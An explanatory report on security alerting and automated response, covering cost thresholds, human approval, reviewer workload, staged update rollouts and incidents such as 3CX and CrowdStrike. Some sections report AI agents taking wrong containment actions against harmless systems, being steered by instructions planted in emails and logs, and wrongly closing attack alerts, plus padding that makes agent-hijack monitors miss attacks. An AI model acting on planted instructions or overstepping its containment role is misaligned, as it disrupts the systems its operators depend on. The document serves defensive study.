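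No detector trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo, a collection that includes recorded agent runs. The logistic regression flagged 22.4% of the harmless runs there and 22.5% of the hijacked ones. AlignmentCheck, a ready-made monitor from Meta, did better. It prompts a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request, and with Llama 3.3 it had an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo. Its standard decision rule would still have a precision of only 0.096 at a 2% attack rate. Replacing Llama with Claude Sonnet 5.5 raised the precision to 0.320 on AgentDojo, but the same combination had a precision of 0.054 on AgentDrift.

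An attacker could also make these detectors miss attacks. The logistic regression had learned that tool outputs tend to be short in hijacked sessions. Adding 1,200 characters of padding to the attacker's text cut the logistic regression's detection rate from 77.1% to 3.3% and the neural network's to zero. Abbasi and colleagues did not test whether the padded attacks would still hijack an agent.

Their results concern their own detectors, one reconstruction of a published design and one monitor, mostly on synthetic data, and AgentDojo supplied only 392 harmless runs. The setting is also an audit, in which an alert sends a finished session to an analyst. If the system cut agents off automatically instead, each of those 12 false alerts would interrupt a task.

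### When acting is worth the cost

A precision of 0.076 can still be good enough, depending on what the action does and what a miss would cost. Let p be the probability that an item is a threat, C_FP the cost of acting on a harmless item, and C_FN the cost of letting a threat through. Acting does harm only if the item is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Leaving the item alone has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

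p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose wrongly holding an email costs $5 in delay and staff time, and a phishing email that gets through costs $500 on average. The company should hold any email that has more than a 5/505 chance of being phishing, or about 1%. Now suppose wrongly isolating a server costs $20,000 and missing an intrusion on it costs $200,000. The company should isolate the server only if the chance of an intrusion is above 20,000/220,000, or about 9%. A missed intrusion costs 400 times as much as a missed phishing email, but the threshold depends on the ratio between the costs of the two errors. Isolating the server requires stronger evidence because a missed intrusion costs only 10 times as much as a false alarm, compared with 100 times for a missed phishing email.

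With the email costs, the best threshold for the phishing detector in the first table is almost exactly 1. At that threshold, false alarms and misses each cost about $79,000, for a total of $158,000. The total rises to $261,000 at a threshold of 2 and $421,000 at 3. With the threshold at 1, 19 out of 20 held emails are harmless, and many companies would think the filter was broken. Requiring a precision near 90%, however, would raise the cost of errors to about $489,000, almost as much as the $500,000 the company would lose with no filter.

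The 5% precision is an average over all held emails. An email that just reaches the threshold has about a 1% chance of being phishing, which is the break-even point, and emails with higher scores raise the average.

If cutting off a suspect agent had the same costs as isolating the server, the logistic regression's alerts would need to be right 9% of the time to justify it, but they are right only 7.6% of the time. If all the harmless sessions were ordinary ones, the alerts would be right 11.7% of the time, and cutting the agent off would be worthwhile on average. If all the harmless sessions were hard ones, it would be a clear mistake.

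Operators can sometimes wait after an alarm before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* derives how long to wait, as a compromise between acting on every alarm and ignoring them all. In its simulations, a simplified version of this policy did better than several common rules, including acting after a fixed number of alarms. Waiting is more suitable for a suspicious user account than for malware that is already encrypting files.

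### What the cost rule assumes

The rule needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that one in ten of the items a detector rates at 10% should really be a threat. Many detectors don't produce them. If a model learns from equal numbers of attacks and harmless sessions, its scores are calibrated for traffic in which half of all sessions are attacks. The correction is to convert the score into odds and multiply them by the real odds of an attack. A score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. If 2% of sessions are attacks, the real odds are 1 to 49, so the corrected odds are 4 to 49, a probability of about 7.5%. A system that used the uncorrected 80% would isolate the server, even though 7.5% is below the break-even point.

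This correction works only if nothing but the attack rate has changed. When Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors on five unfamiliar types of work, the scores changed too. In three of the five, the text-based detector typically gave harmless sessions odds of being an attack that were 170 to 1,700 times as high as those it gave harmless sessions in its training data. Resetting the threshold on 200 unlabelled local sessions reduced the logistic regression's false alarms, but the neural network then caught only 12% to 27% of attacks in a calculation that assumed a 2% attack rate. A threshold that is right at release can also become wrong over time.

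The costs are also guesses. Wrongly isolating a server might cost $5,000 at night and $80,000 on the busiest day of the year, which would put the break-even between 2.4% and 29%. The cost of a miss is even harder to estimate, because most malware that gets through may do little damage and a few cases may account for nearly all the losses.

The rule also assumes that acting on a real threat prevents the harm. If isolating a server saved only half the loss, because the intruder had already copied some of the data, the break-even would rise from 9% to about 17%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026), a proposal for testing defences against faked video and voice calls, counts an attack as prevented only if the victim has not done what the attacker wanted, so a correct alarm that comes after the transfer does not count. The paper also proposes reporting the share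 of harmless calls that go ahead undisturbed, since a defence could score well on prevention simply by intervening in every call.

Correct actions also have a cost, because isolating a server takes it offline whether or not it is infected. If the disruption costs $20,000 either way, the break-even probability is 20,000/200,000, or 10%, which is a small change. But if the disruption costs more than the attack would, isolation isn't worthwhile even when the operator is certain the server is infected.

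Correlated error can make the rule too permissive, first by inflating p. Suppose 1 file in 10,000 is malicious, and an antivirus engine flags 90% of malicious files and 1% of harmless ones. One flag multiplies the odds that a file is malicious by 90, which raises the probability to about 0.9%. If a second engine of the same quality also flags the file, and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, the odds rise by another factor of 90 and the probability reaches about 45%. But if the second engine runs on the first one's technology, its flag adds no evidence, and the probability stays at 0.9%. An operator who treated the two flags as independent would isolate the server on a tenth of the evidence the rule requires.

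Correlation also makes wrong actions more expensive. The $20,000 is the cost of wrongly isolating one server while the others keep working. Suppose 100 servers run the same program, and the detector correctly gives it a 10% chance of being malicious. Isolating any one server looks worthwhile, because the expected cost is $18,000, against $20,000 for leaving it alone. But a single verdict covers all 100, so if the company acts on it, there is a 90% chance that it wrongly takes them all offline together. With no spare servers to take over the work, that might cost $5 million instead of $2 million. Acting then has an expected cost of $4.5 million, while not acting has an expected cost of $2 million, from a 10% chance of losing $20 million. The break-even probability rises to 20%.

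Losses from missed attacks can grow in the same way. If 100 simultaneous intrusions cost $50 million instead of $20 million, as they easily could with ransomware that spreads by itself, the break-even is back at 9%. So correlation calls for a higher threshold only when it raises the cost per wrong action faster than the cost per miss. This is likely when a wrong verdict would hit every machine but an attacker would exploit only a few, as happened at 3CX.

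### 3CX, March 2023

3CX makes business phone software and has more than 600,000 customers with 12 million users, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2025). Attackers linked to North Korea got into the company after an employee installed a trading program the attackers had tampered with. They reached the systems 3CX used to build its desktop app and added malicious code to the app. 3CX then signed the infected versions and sent them to customers as ordinary updates.

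On 22 March 2023, SentinelOne began to see a spike in detections of the 3CX app by its product, which watches what programs do and quarantined the app by default. The same day, a customer asked on 3CX's forum whether other antivirus products were doing this too (Goodin, 2023, *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action*). The chief executive, Nick Galea, later told CyberScoop that antivirus products flagged the app quite often, so 3CX had not taken the warning very seriously (*‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack*). The company uploaded the app to VirusTotal, where no engine flagged it, and took no further action.

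Fortinet, another security vendor, says that many organisations also took the alerts for false positives and set exceptions for the app in their security products. On 29 March the security firm CrowdStrike announced that the app was malicious. 3CX confirmed the attack the next day and told customers to uninstall the app.

It was reasonable to suspect a false alarm. Euro Security's *Backdoor in 3CX VoIP software* reports that Microsoft Defender wrongly classified many Zoom links as malicious in the same week. But an alert that is probably false can still be worth a day's work. Suppose 1 in 500 alerts about the app was real, an investigation cost $5,000, and an undetected infected update would cost customers $50 million. Investigating would be worthwhile if the chance of a real threat were above 0.01%, and 1 in 500 is 20 times that. A day might have been enough. Palo Alto Networks says in *The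 3CX Supply Chain Attack* that its researchers needed almost a day to work out why the company's own product had blocked the update.

3CX gave the clean VirusTotal result too much weight. If many engines pass a new file because it carries a valid digital signature from a known company, their results are closer to one piece of evidence than to dozens. The security firm Huntress (2023) also found that the malware waited seven days before contacting its controllers, so a quick test would have shown nothing unusual. The alerts were better evidence because some of the products that raised them were reacting to the app's behaviour, not to a detection signature that one vendor could have copied from another, which made a shared mistake less likely. Risky Biz News argued that when four or five vendors flag the same app, its maker should take a look.

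BTW Media later reviewed the evidence and concluded that there had been early warnings and confusion over whether they were false, but found no proof that an executive had knowingly ignored conclusive evidence for a week. 3CX conceded that its handling of alerts "needed significant improvement" and opened an alerts forum that staff monitor around the clock.

The attackers seem to have used their access on very few victims. BTW Media reported that Kaspersky, another antivirus company, found a more capable backdoor on fewer than ten machines. Kaspersky could not observe every infected machine, so there may have been more. Axios, in *North Korea-linked 3CX supply chain attack was actually two attacks* (2023), reported that the targets were a handful of cryptocurrency firms. Other customers were still at risk, because an earlier stage of the malware could read their browser history.

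### How aggressively to block

Supporters of aggressive blocking can point to the week before 29 March, when SentinelOne's default quarantine stopped the infected installers from running while people were still debating whether the alerts were real. Palo Alto Networks' product blocked the malware's code at 127 customers between 9 and 30 March, according to BTW Media. Both companies have an interest in this account, but the dates support it. If blocking had required human approval, the decision would have fallen to people who mostly believed the alerts were false.

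Misses are also harder to undo and easier to overlook. Staff can restore a quarantined program, but they can't get stolen data back. BTW Media observes that a block that interrupts phone calls produces complaints at once, while nobody sees the attack it may have prevented. An operator who adjusts the threshold in response to complaints will therefore tend to raise it too far.

The same blocks are also an argument against a lower threshold. Palo Alto Networks says its product cut off call centres, and that some customers overrode it because they thought their business needs outweighed the risk. Those customers lost their protection during a real attack. A lower threshold can even increase the number of missed attacks if it leads more customers to override the product. Suppose lowering the threshold raises a vendor's detection rate from 80% to 90%, but the extra false alarms raise the share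 of customers who switch off blocking from 5% to 20%. The share of attacks it stops across all customers then falls from 76% to 72%.

Even a near-certain detection doesn't always justify an automatic response. Huntress sent customers 2,783 incident reports about copies of the 3CX app that matched known malicious files, so there was little doubt about the verdict. It still urged customers to remove the software rather than isolating their computers automatically, because isolation could have taken their phone systems offline. This goes against the simple cost rule, under which a near-certain threat always justifies acting, but it makes sense if disruption counts as a harm even when the verdict is right. Quarantining only the app was much less disruptive, since 3CX also offered a version that ran in a web browser.

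## Choosing which actions run without human approval

Besides setting a threshold, operators have to decide which actions the system may take alone and which need someone's approval first. Huntress, for example, chose not to isolate 3CX customers' computers automatically. An alert can have one response that should run automatically and another that should need approval.

### Ranking the actions

Whether an action should run without human approval usually depends on three things. The first is reversibility, or how quickly and completely staff can undo a mistake, including its effects outside the system. The second is reach, or how many people and machines a mistake affects, including those that depend on the blocked item. The third is how much damage a real attacker could do while the action waits for approval.

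An operator can take each action through four steps:

1. If staff can't undo the action, require approval first, and look for a reversible action that stops the same threat.
2. If staff can undo it within minutes and a mistake would only inconvenience one person, let it run automatically.
3. For any other action, compare the expected cost of waiting for a reviewer with the expected cost of acting immediately, using the same reasoning as the cost rule. If waiting is cheaper, require approval. If acting is cheaper, let the action run automatically with an expiry, meaning that it ends after a set time unless a person extends it.
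4. Imagine that the same wrong verdict hits every machine or account at once. If the company could not tolerate that, cap the number of automatic actions or exclude the most important machines.

Suppose a detector gives a 10% chance that an intruder is on a laptop. Isolating the laptop wrongly costs $100 plus $50 for each hour it lasts, while a real intruder does $10,000 of extra damage for each hour the laptop stays connected. If a reviewer needs two hours to get to the alert, isolating immediately has an expected cost of 0.9 × $200 = $180, and waiting has an expected cost of 0.1 × $20,000 = $2,000, so the system should isolate the laptop without waiting for approval. If a reviewer could decide in five minutes, isolating immediately would cost about $94 and waiting about $83, so waiting would be slightly better. Whether an action should need approval therefore depends partly on staffing,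 which affects how quickly alerts are reviewed.

The table applies the steps to four common actions.

| Action | Undoing a mistake | Reach of one mistake | Cost of waiting | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold an email | Minutes, while the message is in quarantine | Usually one recipient | The recipient may give away a password | Automatic |
| Isolate a laptop | Minutes, once someone looks at it | One employee | The intruder may reach other machines | Automatic with expiry |
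| Disable an administrator | Minutes, if another administrator can log in | Every system the account runs | The intruder may switch off defences and erase backups | Automatic with a short expiry if another administrator remains, otherwise approval first |
| Delete a file | Only from a backup | Every program that needs the file | Almost none once the file is in quarantine | Approval first |

Deleting a file is the easiest case to decide. Quarantine already stops the file from running, so deleting it immediately gains almost nothing and removes the option of restoring it from quarantine. Holding an email is nearly as easy to decide, but Microsoft's service eventually deletes quarantined mail, including messages nobody has reviewed. The operator should notify recipients well before the deletion deadline.

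The administrator's account is the hardest case because wrongly disabling it and failing to disable it when it is stolen can both do serious harm. Someone who steals it can do more damage in ten minutes than an intruder on an ordinary laptop can in a day. But a company that disables the account by mistake may lock out the person who would have fixed the mistake, much as Cloudflare's customers could not log in to switch off their misfiring rules. One remedy is an emergency account that no detector can disable. It needs unusually strong protection, since automatic containment would not stop an attacker who gained access to it. A milder action, such as ending the administrator's sessions and requiring a new login, may also be enough.

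Making automated actions expire limits the damage from a wrong one, but it also lets a real intruder back in if nobody has reviewed the case in time, for example when an action expires after four hours and reviewers take five. Expiry also achieves little if the detector repeats the action a minute later on the same evidence, as happened to the Webroot customer whose files went back into quarantine at every restart. After an action expires, the system should need new evidence or a person's decision before repeating it.

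The FBI gives broadly similar advice. In a notice of 5 December 2026, it asked organisations to let basic containment, such as revoking stolen credentials and isolating systems, run automatically and to have staff review it afterwards (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). It asked that a person approve payments first, since they are hard to recover. The FBI also listed 102 internet addresses linked to attacks, but warned organisations to confirm that attackers still controlled each one before blocking it, because cloud providers pass addresses from one customer to another. An address that an attacker used in November could belong to a customer's server in January, so even a block that was correct at first needs an expiry date.

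### How fast attackers move

The main argument for acting before a human approves is that attacks move quickly, and they became faster in late 2026. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a warning about attacks by AI agents. The agency had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, with automated tools trying to exploit weaknesses across an organisation's internet-facing services "in quick succession" (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*). Some caused downtime, and others gave the attackers a foothold inside the network.

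Other agencies have reported how quickly such attacks can happen. An FBI alert of 13 November described ARTEX, a free tool that uses language-model agents to carry out an intrusion from the first scan to the theft of data. Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026) reports that in some incidents the attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. The Dutch NCSC tested ARTEX in a laboratory, where it took over an outdated server running GitLab, a program for storing code, in 35 minutes and for €2 (YAC News, *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says*, 2026). *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) also describes breaches of corporate networks within hours.

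The 35 minutes come from a test on a badly maintained machine and the three hours from the faster incidents, so these figures aren't averages. They are still enough to rule out some practices, such as leaving an evening alert for the morning shift. Human approval can still work if someone opens the alert promptly, because a ten-minute review that starts at once would finish in time even against the attack in the Dutch test.

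Faster reaction is also only part of the NCSC's advice. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the attackers mostly rely on leaked or default passwords, weak programming interfaces and misconfigured systems. Fixing these weaknesses leaves a detector with fewer emergencies to handle. Several of the recommended defences are automatic actions that rank well in the procedure above. A rate limit, for example, greatly slows an attacking agent while delaying a human visitor only briefly. The agency also recommends honeytokens, which are decoys such as fake credentials placed where no legitimate user would go. An alert from a decoy has few innocent explanations, so it can justify a more disruptive automatic action than an ordinary alert can.

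Suspicious traffic may come from a company's own security tests. ARTEX and similar tools began as software for authorised testing, and Constantin reports that attackers may label their traffic "authorized" or "security-scan". An operator therefore can't rely on such labels to exempt traffic. Registering the machines and dates of planned tests in advance is safer.

### Cisco, 23 January 2024

Automatic isolation can also take healthy computers offline. On 23 January 2024, Cisco's Secure Endpoint, a product that watches computers for attacks, began reporting wscript.exe as malicious. This Windows program runs scripts, including many that administrators use for routine work. Just after noon, a customer reported high-severity alerts about it on several versions of Cisco's software and said the alerts were putting multiple computers into isolation. About ten hours later, users were sharing a notice,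 possibly published earlier that day, in which Cisco acknowledged the false detection and said it was still looking for the cause.

The detection's name contained the first ten characters of the file's digital fingerprint. That suggests a wrong verdict on one exact file, which is closer to a faulty signature than to a learned model misclassifying behaviour. It is unclear how the verdict came about or how many computers went offline.

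For a single laptop, isolating first would have been defensible under step 3. It fails at step 4 because nearly every Windows computer has wscript.exe, so for customers who had set up automatic isolation, one entry in Cisco's database could isolate nearly every Windows computer on their network. A rule that stopped automatic isolation when many machines reported the same file within minutes would have limited the damage. It would also have limited the response to a real worm, which can look much the same at first.

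Cisco had a similar failure in April 2022, when a false detection involving svchost.exe, another Windows component, isolated machines at several customers. One customer saw the alert on all its servers and none of its desktop computers, which is worse than the reverse. More than an hour after the first reports, a customer had run the checks it had time for, found no threat and was still investigating. Cisco confirmed the false alarm a few minutes later. Requiring approval would have kept those servers online, but only if someone had been willing to leave a severe alert unanswered for over an hour.

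The vendor's reviewers can also be wrong. During another false detection, in April 2024, a customer asked Cisco's threat researchers to re-examine the flagged files, and the researchers closed the case right away. Cisco later acknowledged the error.

### How many alerts people can review

Suppose a company's detectors raise 10,000 alerts a day and an analyst needs ten minutes to review each one. Reviewing them all would take 100,000 minutes a day, or about 208 eight-hour shifts. Analysts at large organisations face even more, tens of thousands of alerts a day, according to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026), a study of security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that handle a company's alerts. Ten analysts working eight-hour shifts could spend about 29 seconds on each of the 10,000 alerts. If they spent ten minutes on each, they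 would review 480 and leave 95% unopened.

A team that can keep up on average may still be too slow. If alerts arrive at random and the length of a review varies widely around ten minutes, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait for a single analyst:

wait = 10 minutes × u / (1 − u)

Here u is the share of the analyst's time spent on reviews. At 80%, the average wait is 40 minutes. Less than one extra alert an hour raises u to 95% and the average wait to 190 minutes, which is longer than some of the attackers in the FBI's alert needed to gain privileged access.

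Approval therefore works only for actions that produce few requests, and only if reviewers have time to spare. If 40 of the 10,000 alerts propose an action that needs approval, one analyst on duty around the clock would be busy 28% of the time, and the average wait would be about four minutes. That takes three shifts instead of 208. The wait stays short because the analyst is idle for most of the shift, though a manager may see that idle time as waste.

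A faulty detection can flood even this queue. If it triggers requests to isolate 2,000 computers at once, reviewing them one by one takes about 42 shifts. Grouping the requests by file lets an analyst decide them all quickly, but a wrong decision then affects all 2,000 computers. A second reviewer is probably worth the extra ten minutes.

### Fatigue and over-reliance

Reviewers may also get worse at their job when nearly every alert is false. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines alert fatigue as a state in which one or more measures, such as the false-positive rate or the decline in analysts' decision quality, exceed what a site can tolerate. Its evidence for this decline, however, consists of analysts' own perceptions and practitioner reports.

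A 2022 study by Alahmadi and colleagues, cited in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026), is also qualitative. It examines how analysts see their alarms, so the "99% false positives" in its title is not a measured error rate and is unsuitable for a staffing model.

Many of the alerts that wear analysts down are benign triggers, which Tsegai and colleagues describe as cases where a rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern but the activity is legitimate in that particular company. An administrator who runs a script on 50 machines at midnight may look just like an intruder. Telling the two apart takes local knowledge, such as the maintenance schedule, and a reviewer without it will do little better than the detector.

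A tired reviewer who rejects nearly every proposed isolation can look like a good one, because fewer healthy computers are isolated and fewer people complain. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 isolations, 100 of them in response to real intrusions. An attentive reviewer who rejects 95% of the wrong isolations and 5% of the right ones leaves 45 healthy computers isolated and 5 intrusions uncontained. A tired reviewer who rejects 99% of the wrong isolations and 60% of the right ones leaves only 9 healthy computers isolated but 60 intrusions uncontained.

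Over-reliance is the opposite failure, in which reviewers approve whatever the system proposes. All 900 wrong isolations then go ahead, and the approval step only adds delay. There seem to be few measurements of this in security teams. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes an experiment with 25 students and 15 practitioners to test whether presenting the detector's confidence better improves their decisions, but leaves running it to future work. Operators can roughly estimate their own reviewers' error rate by adding requests they know are wrong to the queue, with the action disabled, and counting how many are approved.

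### Language-model agents as reviewers

If people can't read 10,000 alerts, software might do it for them. The NCSC envisions "blue" agents that detect and contain breaches at machine speed, Futurescot reports. But the agency also argues, in *One does not simply defend agentically*, that defenders can't use AI the way attackers can. One likely reason is that an attacker's agent can break things with little harm to its owner, while a defender's agent works on systems its own company needs. The NCSC and its partner agencies also say in their guidance that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

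Tsegai and colleagues measured how well agents handle the first round of review, in which a reviewer closes each alert or passes it to a more experienced analyst. They replayed four days of recorded network activity that included an attack and took 1,247 alerts from it, of which 225 came from the attack. For each alert, the agent could search the surrounding logs before deciding. They tested five common ways of organising such an agent, all using GPT-4.1. The best wrongly closed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst 70.2%.

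The agents made errors partly because they treated an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. One design, which uses each search result to choose the next step, closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned records. Having the agents check their own work added more errors than it removed. In one design, self-review corrected 16 decisions and made 79 correct ones wrong. In another, it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong.

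The researchers then built AIDA, which divides the work among three agents. The first gives a verdict, the second challenges it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and the third decides. The third agent requires stronger evidence to close an alert than the other designs did. AIDA closed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. Its scores imply that about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts were sent to analysts. If those error rates held at a company with 10,000 alerts a day, 10 of them from attacks, analysts would receive about 127 alerts a day, less than three shifts of work.

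There is good reason to doubt that they would hold, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two web-server rules that had not flagged anything harmless in the sample. Passing on only the alerts from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA. Nobody could have known that in advance, but it makes the test a poor guide to networks where attacks and ordinary work trigger the same rules. The result for self-review is more convincing, since the agents did badly even on these relatively easy alerts. The test also compared only machines, so an operator can't learn from it how many of these alerts a person would have closed by mistake, given either ten minutes or 29 seconds for each.

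The ranking of actions should also include closing an alert. Staff can reopen a closed alert with a click, but normally nobody looks at it again, so a wrong closure is close to irreversible in practice. An agent that may close alerts without approval needs at least as much scrutiny as one that may isolate laptops.

Industry claims often leave out how many attacks the system misses. SecurityBrief UK quotes a speaker, Spence, as saying that AI agents can cut analysts' tickets by over 90%, but gives no such figure. One of the five designs in Tsegai and colleagues' study would achieve that reduction. It investigated each alert three times, took a majority vote and sent 8.5% of alerts to analysts, but it closed 54.2% of the attack alerts.

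Agents with the power to contain threats have shown the opposite weakness. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models on 40 simulated incidents each. In every incident, an attacker started with a phishing email and worked towards stealing data. The model could read logs and emails, isolate computers, block domains and reset users' accounts. The table gives the share of incidents in which each model took any containment action, and the share in which it took at least one wrong one. The last column divides the second share by the first.

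| Model | Any containment | At least one wrong action | Wrong action, when it acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% |

Barnes credits Sonnet 4.5 with partial restraint because it waited longest and had the fewest incidents with a wrong action. But when it did act, it made a mistake about as often as DeepSeek 3.2 (last column), so most of its advantage came from doing nothing in more than a third of the incidents. Despite these percentages, most of the models' actions were right, with roughly four wrong actions for every ten right ones. The models always identified the real threat when they acted, and their mistakes came from also acting against something harmless after containing it.

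The models took 46% to 62% of their containment actions before fetching trusted evidence about the target. An operator could block such actions in software, without relying on the model's judgment. The attacker had also planted instructions in the incidents' emails and logs, and the most effective kind influenced the models' actions in 15% to 25% of incidents. An attacker could use this method to make a company's own defences take its servers offline.

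Barnes ran the test on simulated logs, did not compare the models with human experts, and used a scoring system that did not penalise a model for failing to contain an attack. The models date from 2025, so the exact rates are probably out of date. A newer benchmark, *SecRespond* (2026), gave 23 models the disk contents and security alerts of 10 compromised cloud computers and asked for a full account of each intrusion and a plan to repair the damage. The models reliably found the problems that alerts had pointed to but struggled with intrusions that had raised no alert. None produced a complete result for any of the ten computers, though that is a demanding standard and a partial result can still save an analyst hours. An agent that misses intrusions when there is no alert shouldn't declare a computer clean, so if there was strong evidence of a real attack, a person should decide when to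 end the computer's isolation.

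## Testing a detection update and releasing it in stages

A company that lets a detector quarantine files on its own gives the same permission to every later version, including one with a new fault. Vendors therefore test updates before release, and careful vendors send them to a few machines first. In guidance written with the FBI and Australia's national cyber security centre, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2024) asks software makers to put configuration changes through the same phases as code. Most detection updates are configuration changes, since they give software already on the machine a new signature, rule or set of instructions to read.

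### Five steps from test to full release

1. Tests on known harmless files. The vendor scans a collection of clean files with the new version and examines anything it flags. This takes minutes or hours and catches gross errors, such as a signature that matches part of Windows. It can't reveal a false alarm on a file missing from the collection, such as a program one hospital wrote for itself.
2. Shadow mode, which means running the new version on live data and recording its decisions without carrying them out. It reveals false alarms on customers' own programs and shows how many alerts to expect, but someone has to check which flags are wrong. It can't show what would break if the system acted on them.
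3. A small first group, often called a canary. CISA suggests that the vendor's own staff go first and a limited number of customers next. The actions are now real, so this step catches crashes, slow computers and programs that stop working because a file they need is in quarantine. It misses faults that depend on equipment nobody in the group has, or on something that doesn't happen while the vendor is watching, such as the monthly payroll run.
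4. Wider rings, each larger than the last. They bring in rarer combinations of hardware and software, and they reveal problems of scale, such as thousands of machines asking the same server for a verdict. A fault that waits for a particular date can still get through.
5. Full release. Any remaining fault now reaches everyone who can have it, and no machines are left on the old version for comparison. The vendor has to keep watching, with the old version ready for a rollback.

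All five steps are better at finding false alarms and breakages than missed threats. If an update makes a rule too narrow, no customer in any ring complains about the malware it lets through, so the vendor also has to run each version against known malicious samples.

### How many clean files are enough

Suppose a detector wrongly flags a share p of harmless files, and the vendor tests it on n independent ones. The chance that it flags none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

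(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

A test on 10,000 files with no false alarms shows only that the false alarm rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. Showing that it is below one in a million takes 3 million files without a false alarm, or about 4.7 million if there is one. The test is also hard to pass, because a detector needs a real rate of about 1 in 28 million to have a 90% chance of getting through 3 million files without a false alarm.

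In shadow mode, the antivirus service in the earlier example, which checked 50 million files an hour, would get through three million in under four minutes. But if those checks covered only 150 different files, each on many computers, the vendor would have only 150 independent results, and the upper bound would be about 2%. Ten versions of one program would also count as fewer than ten independent results, because they share most of their code.

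The bound also applies only to the kind of files in the collection. Suppose 2% of the files on customers' machines are in-house programs that the vendor has never seen, and the detector wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of them. The overall rate is then 1 in 50,000, or 20 times the limit the vendor thought it had shown, and testing another 3 million popular programs wouldn't reveal the problem.

### How large the first group should be

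The same formula works for machines. If a fault affects 1% of them, the chance that a random group of 300 includes at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If the fault affects 0.1% of machines, the chance drops to 26%, and the vendor needs a group of about 3,000 to bring it back to 95%. Such a fault would still affect 2,000 of 2 million machines.

The first machines to receive an update are rarely a random sample, however. The vendor's own staff probably have recent laptops, and customers who volunteer for early updates tend to keep their systems in good order. If a fault affects only old shop tills, a group without tills will not reveal it, whether the group has 300 machines or 30,000. CISA advises vendors to consider devices' operating systems, hardware brands, firmware, settings, connection speeds and locations as well as their number. For example, a vendor could draw 300 machines at random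 from each of ten main types, 3,000 in all. A fault that affects 1% of any one type would then have a 95% chance of appearing in the group.

The group can include an affected machine without anyone noticing the fault. If only half of the affected machines send a signal that the vendor recognises as a fault, the 95% falls to 78%. A crash is usually obvious, but a wrong quarantine, like the wrong blocks during Cloudflare's outage, can look like a correct one.

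### McAfee, April 2010

BetaNews' *One very false positive* reports that in April 2010 the antivirus company McAfee sent many of its business customers a signature file that quarantined svchost.exe, the program Windows uses to run background services, including networking. Malware often poses as one of these services, so signatures have to account for svchost.exe launching it, but McAfee's update removed svchost.exe itself. BetaNews guessed that the cause was a single wrong character in the signature file.

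One customer reported that a whole fleet of computers was restarting. McAfee published a repair tool early on Friday, but the damaged computers couldn't download it because they had lost their network connection. The company advised customers to transfer the tool on portable media, but on many of the machines USB drives also depended on svchost.exe.

Scanning a working copy of every supported Windows version, with quarantine switched on, would very probably have exposed this error without the need for millions of clean files. An average false-alarm rate doesn't show how many machines hold each file, so a vendor also needs a rule that any false alarm on a core Windows file blocks the release.

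### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 crashed computers rather than producing a wrong verdict. It affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Microsoft figures cited in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. These were under 1% of all Windows devices, but they included machines at hospitals and airlines.

CrowdStrike's sensor, the program on each customer's computer, compares activity there with patterns that the company sends from the cloud. In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a type of pattern for detecting attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between this type's definition, which listed 21 inputs, and the sensor's code, which supplied only 20.

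The mismatch was harmless as long as a pattern accepted any value in the 21st field, because the sensor then did not need to read it. All 12 automated test cases had such a wildcard there, as did the patterns CrowdStrike released in March and April. On 19 July it released two more, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. The sensor tried to read an input that did not exist, read past the end of the list in memory, and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's validation program had passed the pattern because it was also designed for 21 inputs.

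CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists the success of four earlier patterns among the reasons for releasing the new ones. If those successes were independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would still be 53%. They also gave no information about a field that none of the four patterns used.

CrowdStrike released new versions of its sensor in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It did not release patterns in stages or let customers delay them. Customers who had stayed on an older sensor still received the faulty pattern, and their computers could crash if that sensor was version 7.11 or later.

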